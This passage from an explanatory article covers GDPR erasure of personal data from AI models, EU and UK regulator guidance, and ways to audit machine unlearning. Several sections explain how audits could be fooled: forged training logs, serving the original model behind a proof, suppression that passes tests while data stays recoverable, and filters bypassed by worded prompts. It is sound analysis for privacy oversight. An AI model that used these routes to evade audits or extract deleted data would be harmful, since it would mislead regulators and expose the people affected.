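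Following a ruling by the EU's highest court, the EDPB accepts that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. For example, a customer who can only send messages to the assistant may have no realistic way to get Keller's address, while the company's engineers can extract it from the weights. The company then holds personal data, even if the customer doesn't.

The draft also limits what a company can achieve by restricting access. A contract that forbids customers from extracting data can support technical measures but doesn't count as a legal prohibition. Encryption is reversible by design, so a company that destroys its keys, as in the Linera system, would still have to consider whether someone could break the encryption. The EDPB recommends repeating the assessment from time to time because extraction methods improve, and it expects AI agents to make them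 cheaper.

These guidelines can help a company decide whether it has anything to erase, but they don't explain how to erase it, since the EDPB expressly does not interpret laws that require erasure in them.

### Hard to delete, so harder to justify collecting

The second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers private companies that train models on text collected from websites, such as the choir's. It doesn't cover a company's use of its own customer records.

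The EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology, but it lists this among the consequences that count against them. Most private developers justify scraping by claiming a legitimate interest, which they have to balance against the interests of the people whose data they collect. The greater the impact on those people, the weaker the developer's case. So a developer who argues that removal is impossible is also giving a reason it should have collected less data.

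The draft recommends removing duplicates from training data to reduce memorization. This fits the relearning experiments, in which text that had appeared more often in training was more likely to come back.

The EDPB discusses unlearning only for special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. A developer that has collected such data by accident, despite taking precautions, has to delete it from its datasets as soon as it finds it or someone makes a plausible request. It also has to test the model and filter its output. If the model still reveals such data, the developer must act immediately, for example by strengthening the filters, and in the longer term consider unlearning or something equally effective.

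The EDPB accepts filters as a first response and adds that unlearning algorithms may offer an alternative to filters or retraining if they can one day guarantee deletion. A home address isn't normally in a special category, so this part of the draft doesn't settle what Keller's company must do.

### Can a filter count as erasure?

An output filter checks a model's answers before users see them and blocks certain ones. In the ICO's 2024 consultation, which drew 28 responses, developers and industry groups argued that filters should be the main way to handle requests for erasure and rectification. They said that once a model has been trained on personal data, retraining it to remove one person's influence is impractical or technically impossible, but the application built on the model can still stop the data from reaching anyone. One large developer argued that the companies deploying models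 should bear most of the responsibility.

The argument about cost is reasonable, and if the model runs only on the company's servers, a good filter may protect Keller better than a poor attempt at unlearning.

But the filter does not change the model's weights. The ICO replied that filters may not be enough because they "do not actually remove the data from the model". It expects organizations to have ways to carry out requests for the training data and, if the model contains personal data, for the trained model too. It also complained that developers had supplied no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures for doing this. It warned that developers' use of the data may be unlawful if they lack effective tools.

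Civil society groups objected that users can get around filters with carefully worded prompts. The campaign group Privacy International argues in *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* that filters are inherently unreliable because they can't cover every case. It wants regulators to stop companies from distributing models until people have adequate means to exercise their rights. A filter may also create a new record about Keller, because the provider has to store something that identifies whose address to block.

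The EDPB also notes in its 2024 opinion that measures applied to a model's output can make personal data harder to obtain through queries, but may do nothing to stop someone from extracting it directly from the model.

In October 2026, the ICO published a report on ten developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All had made or promised changes, including clearer information and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO acknowledged that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK law and is raising the issue with the government.

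According to Hunton, the report treats a model as potentially subject to data protection law if training data is embedded in a way that lets someone single out a person, link records about them or extract the data. Regulators have to decide this case by case. Developers can't use technical complexity as an excuse, and they need effective ways for people to exercise several rights, including erasure.

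However, the promised changes may do little for Keller. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists the five areas the ICO focused on: legitimate interests, special category data, transparency, the right of access and the right to object. The list does not include erasure or rectification.

Even before any unlearning, a developer may struggle to find the data it has been asked to erase. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* summarizes the ICO's finding that many developers don't sufficiently understand whether their training data contains personal data, and that they struggle with requests when they can't easily find the person in it. A developer would also need to find the choir page to exclude it from a new training run.

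### A proposed exemption for disproportionate effort

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would sometimes allow developers to suppress special category data instead of deleting it. A developer that found such data in a training set or a model would normally have to remove it. If removal required disproportionate effort, the developer could keep the data but would have to prevent the system from using it in outputs or disclosing it to others.

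The proposal wasn't yet law when the German law firm SKW Schwarz wrote its *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026) in July, and talks on the GDPR amendments were still under way. Even if the EU adopts this wording, it wouldn't directly cover an ordinary home address. It would also leave regulators to decide when effort becomes disproportionate, which could depend on how well unlearning works at the time.

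### Memorized lyrics as copies

A German court has examined a similar question in copyright law. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that their presence in the weights counted as reproduction, even though they were stored only as numerical values. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining doesn't cover memorized works. The ruling was open to appeal.

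The reasoning resembles the EDPB's view that weights can hold personal data in mathematical form, but the court didn't decide anything about the GDPR. The evidence would also be harder to obtain in Keller's case. Simple prompts made ChatGPT produce long passages of the lyrics, and the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. "Lyon" is a single word that a model could easily guess. To show that the weights hold her address, Keller would need something like the comparison with invented customers.

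### When a provider has to keep a deleted record

A record outside the model is much easier to erase, but a court may forbid the provider from erasing it. In May 2025, a US judge hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

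OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the company said it would continue to store some data from the months before. If a user had deleted a chat containing her address that summer, the chat would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI might still have held a copy.

Article 17 allows a company to keep data that it needs for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law. A US court order doesn't by itself create such an obligation, so a provider with European users may face conflicting demands. If Keller's company had to preserve her record for a lawsuit, it could move the record from the assistant's searchable store to a restricted archive. The assistant would then stop using her address, but the company couldn't truthfully tell her that it had erased the address.

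## Can a provider prove that a fact is gone?

Suppose the company unlearns Anna Keller's address and she asks for proof. The company has the original model, the unlearned model and the deleted text, so it can measure how the answers have changed. Keller can only send messages to the assistant. A regulator can demand the training logs and the weights of both models, but then has to verify that the logs are genuine and that customers are talking to the unlearned model.

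### Measuring the change with both models

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a score that a provider can compute after unlearning. Both models read the deleted answer, and the score is the average drop in log-probability over its n tokens:

gap = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ln p_original(yᵢ) − ln p_unlearned(yᵢ)]

Each model predicts the token yᵢ from the question and the correct preceding tokens. Suppose Keller's address has three tokens, and their log-probabilities fall from −0.5, −1 and −0.5 to −6.5, −6 and −7.5. The drops are 6, 5 and 7, so the gap, which is their average, is 6. A typical token is now e⁶ ≈ 400 times less probable, and the whole address is e¹⁸ ≈ 66 million times less probable. For Peter Baumann's address, which the company wants to keep, the gap should be close to zero.

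Tiwary and colleagues call a method auditable if this score separates deleted texts from retained ones. They measure the separation as the chance that a random deleted text has a larger gap than a random retained one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their other criteria are forgetting, retained knowledge and resistance to detection. Resistance to detection is 1 if an outsider reading the model's replies can't tell the forgotten authors from invented ones it never saw.

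The table shows five of the eleven unlearning methods tested. Each was used to make a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights forget 10% of the TOFU authors. DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know".

| Method | Forgetting | Retained knowledge | Resistance to detection | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
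| NPO | 0.93 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

None of the eleven methods met all four criteria. DPO came close but was too easy to detect, and NPO made the model lose too much other knowledge. But the result depends partly on how much the model has to forget. When the same model had to forget only 1% of the authors, which is closer to erasing one customer's address, a method called SatImp nearly passed, scoring 0.97, 0.86, 0.95 and 1.00 on the four criteria.

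The auditability scores are also somewhat inflated because Tiwary and colleagues computed four versions of the score, including one based on the whole next-token distribution, and reported whichever version separated the texts best for each method.

A bigger problem is that a large gap shows only that the answer became less probable. DPO got a near-perfect auditability score with a model that answers some questions about forgotten authors with "I'm not sure I can answer that." This is suppression, and the relearning experiments showed that suppressed answers can return. The company could truthfully report a gap of 6 for Keller's address while the weights still held enough information to recover it.

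### A remedy that keeps the original model running

Tiwary and colleagues add two stages to existing unlearning methods. The first, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further if its audit score is poor. It penalizes any deleted text whose gap is below 6 and any retained text whose gap moves away from zero. In the example above, the penalty on Keller's address has just reached zero. Because GapWiden optimizes the audit score, it reliably produces a good one, but the score is then no longer independent evidence of deletion.

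Widening the gap makes the deletion easier for outsiders to detect, so the second stage, GapVeil, changes how the assistant answers:

1. The original model drafts a reply.
2. The system computes the draft's gap between the original and unlearned models.
3. If the gap is below a threshold, the user receives the draft.
4. Otherwise, the original model drafts again without the content words of the rejected draft, up to three times.
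5. If every draft fails, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

If the threshold is 3, the draft "Anna Keller lives in Lyon" fails because its gap is 6, and the next draft can't contain "Lyon". But the model that writes the drafts has never unlearned anything. The unlearned model only helps to detect forbidden answers, so the method is an output filter, and the ICO's objection that filters leave the data in the model applies. Because of the last step, a flagged draft can still reach the user.

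This explains why the results look so good. When an 8-billion-weight model had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, the average score for retained knowledge across the eleven methods rose from 0.63 to 0.96. The original model had never lost that knowledge. On MUSE's news articles, where deleted and retained texts resemble each other more, the filter blocked many correct answers and the score fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

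The replacement answers can be false. In one example, the original model correctly describes an invented author's father as a nurse, and the filtered system calls him an environmental scientist. For Keller, the assistant might name a city where she has never lived, and she would then have grounds for another complaint.

The method also creates a security risk. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the weights of either model might be able to use the engineered gap to extract the data a person had asked to delete. They therefore restrict the method to models whose weights stay secret.

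### What an outsider can test

Keller can compare the assistant's answers about her with its answers about invented customers. A clear difference is good evidence that the deletion failed, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it succeeded, because she may not have asked the right question. A successful deletion should look like ordinary ignorance, so she has no distinctive sign to look for. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer.

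Membership inference is a more systematic test of whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version compares the model's average loss on the text with its loss on similar texts it never saw. Suppose the loss on Keller's letter is 1.2, and only 2 of 100 comparable unseen letters have a loss that low. Keller's letter was probably in the training data, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. More elaborate versions compare the model with a second one, or train extra models with and without the text.

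The comparable letters are hard to find. If they are newer than Keller's or written in a different style, the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. According to the literature review by Tiwary and colleagues, membership inference gives only weak and confounded signals for large language models. The test also needs token probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. Because it checks only for traces of the letter, the model could pass and still answer "Lyon" because of the choir's web page.

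An extraction test instead checks whether the model can be made to produce the deleted content. It needs no list of similar texts, but it must allow for guessing. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) planted strings in a model's training data and found that simple guessing reproduced about a third of the easily guessed ones, but none that were hard enough to guess. Recovering an easily guessed string therefore isn't evidence that the model memorized it. "Lyon" is easy to guess, so Keller's full street address and postcode would make a far better test.

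### When the tests disagree

Membership inference and extraction can give conflicting results for the same model. Che and colleagues prove that neither controls the other, and they show disagreements in both directions on models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights.

A membership test can detect a text that extraction can't recover. Suppose training on Keller's letter raises the probability of "Lyon" from 1% to 25%, but the model gives three other cities 25% each. Someone who knows the answer can easily measure the increase, but anyone else still has to choose among four equally likely cities. If the same happens at each of four tokens, there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely addresses. Che and colleagues had to design training data to produce this pattern, and it is unknown whether ordinary training produces it.

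Conversely, common membership tests barely detect a text that someone can extract word for word. This can happen when the model's predictions for the original document look normal and it produces the text only after a prompt the auditor doesn't try. The risk is greatest if whoever trained or supplied the model wants it to pass an audit. Unlearning checks can fail in the same way. Che and colleagues ran two unlearning methods until a standard check no longer detected the content, but in most attempts they could still recover it in another way.

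No single audit in the comparison detected every planted leak. A provider that reports a clean result therefore has to describe the test, including the prompts and the chance of guessing the answer. If the company tells Keller only that the model "passed a membership test", someone may still be able to extract her address.

### Looking for what both models still share

With the weights of both models, the company or a regulator can also look for traces that never reach the output. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, ask how much the internal vectors of the two models reveal about whether a text belongs to the forget set. They divide the information in the original model's vectors into two parts:

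information in the original = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Unlearned knowledge is present only in the original model, while residual knowledge is also present in the model after unlearning. Residual knowledge can be estimated by training a simple classifier on each model's vectors and requiring the two classifiers to give matching predictions. The estimate is the initial uncertainty about the label minus the classifiers' average loss.

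If half the texts belong to the forget set, the starting uncertainty is one bit. Suppose both classifiers give every text's correct label a probability of 0.9. Their loss is −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so 0.85 bits of residual knowledge remain in both models. If the classifiers can only guess, the loss is one bit and the residual knowledge is zero.

On TOFU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. A control model retrained without the deleted texts had 0.002 bits, which suggests that the classifiers detect what training left behind rather than some difference in the texts' wording.

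The exact amounts are less reliable than the ranking. Every method started from the same original model, so the two parts should add up to the same total for every method. On Llama they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 bits for RMU, so the estimates must contain sizeable errors.

Goel and colleagues also found that residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks meant to reverse unlearning, at 0.60 to 0.71 depending on the model family, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a strong membership test. High residual knowledge is therefore a useful warning sign, but a low value doesn't rule out recovery. RMU left the least residual knowledge in this audit, but in Xiao and colleagues' test on historical dates, further training restored almost everything RMU had hidden.

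The estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that information remains, but a low value doesn't prove that it is gone. The audit also measures whether the model can recognize a deleted text, not whether it stores the fact. Both models might recognize Keller's letter without storing her city, or store the city because of another document.

### Evidence that a procedure ran

A provider can try to prove that it carried out a certain procedure, rather than test the result. In *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) compare ways to do this when several organizations train one model together without sharing their data. They distinguish completeness, meaning the data's influence is gone, from correctness, meaning the provider ran the stated procedure exactly. The distinction also applies to a company that trains a model alone.

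The company can keep a signed log of Keller's request, the unlearning method and its settings, and a hash of the model before and after. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the hash. If several parties hold copies of the log, as in a blockchain, the company can't secretly rewrite it later. But an entry could be false from the start, because the log doesn't prove that the company ran the method it recorded.

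**Trusted hardware.** Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. The processor signs a report stating which code it loaded there. This method is faster than a cryptographic proof, but the report doesn't guarantee that the code ran to the end without interference, and attackers may still learn secrets from side effects such as timing. Nguyen and colleagues also consider most of these areas too small for large models, so they suggest running only the sensitive steps there.

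**Zero-knowledge proofs** let the company convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The company could publish hashes of the old and new weights and prove that the stated procedure turns the old weights into the new ones, while keeping the weights and Keller's letter secret. This is the strongest evidence that the procedure was carried out correctly, but it also requires the most computation, and proofs take longer to produce as models grow. *ZK-APEX* (2025) develops such proofs for approximate unlearning, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops them for training large language models.

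Nguyen and colleagues add that testing the finished model can't replace this evidence, because a dishonest provider can invent test results without having run the procedure.

### The same weights from different records

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that training can reach the same weights with or without a given record. If so, a regulator could not prove that the influence of Keller's letter is gone by inspecting the weights, even if they matched those of a model trained without it.

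Training usually updates the weights from a small batch of records at a time:

new weights = old weights − η · (average gradient of the batch)

where η sets the step size. Suppose a batch contains Keller's letter, with the gradient (3, 1), and a note about a parcel, with (1, 1). The average is (2, 1). Two other records with gradients (2.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5) have the same average, so they produce exactly the same new weights. Nobody can tell from those weights which batch the company used.

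A training log isn't enough by itself to prove that a fact is gone. In a scheme called proof of learning, the provider saves the model at intervals, along with the records used in each step. A verifier repeats the steps and checks that the results match within a small tolerance. Thudi and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can search for substitute batches that leave out the deleted record but give nearly the same updates, then put them in the log. The forged log appears to show that the model was never trained on Keller's letter, although the provider hasn't changed any weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a provider could use such a log to deny that a text was in its training data.

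Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can't prove unlearning by showing the model's final weights. Others can audit only the claim that the provider ran a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection.

The argument about weights is hard to dispute, but the threat to logs now looks smaller. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how closely forged steps match the real ones. Some mismatch is normal because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than this rounding error, so a verifier with a suitably tight tolerance would catch them.

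Better forgeries may be possible. Thudi and colleagues proved that suitable substitutes almost certainly exist if batches can be as large as the forger likes. Suliman and colleagues found that the equations for an exact forgery can have infinitely many solutions, but few are valid data, such as images with permitted pixel values. They suspect that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible even for simple models. A forger may find it especially hard to replace a record containing a private address, because few other records would push the model towards "Lyon" after Keller's name.

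The verifier also needs a detailed log from the original training run. An 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 1,600 terabytes. Saving it less often takes less storage, but the verifier then has to repeat more steps between saved versions, so more rounding noise builds up.

### What a valid proof leaves open

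Even a perfect proof of execution shows only that the company ran a procedure, not that the procedure removed the fact. The company could prove that it ran 50 steps of gradient ascent on Keller's letter, but gradient ascent often leaves facts recoverable. The same kind of proof is much stronger evidence for exact unlearning. If it shows that training started from random weights and used only the listed records, the deleted letter can't have contributed directly to the new model.

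A dishonest provider could still choose the remaining records to imitate the letter's effect. The proof would be valid because the provider really would train on the listed records, but the letter's influence would survive. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning, adds defences against the two known ways of finding such records.

The proof also covers only the documents the company listed for deletion. If the company missed one, such as the choir's web page, the proof would still be correct even though the deletion was incomplete.

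Customers may not be using the model that the proof describes. A company could use Tiwary and colleagues' sampler to prove honestly that it had produced an unlearned model, but still use the original to answer every customer. The verifier therefore has to link the proof to the system that answers customers, for example by having trusted hardware report the hash of the model it runs. In *TrustErase*, Hendrix, Russo and colleagues (2026) propose a related check in which an authority with secret matrices verifies which unlearning setting an adapter carries, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

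Finally, no proof about one file can show that the company has destroyed every other copy. The original weights are a particular problem because both the log-probability audit and the information-decomposition audit need them, along with the deleted text. If the company keeps these for future audits, it still has Keller's address, but if it destroys them, a regulator who doubts the result can no longer repeat the measurement.
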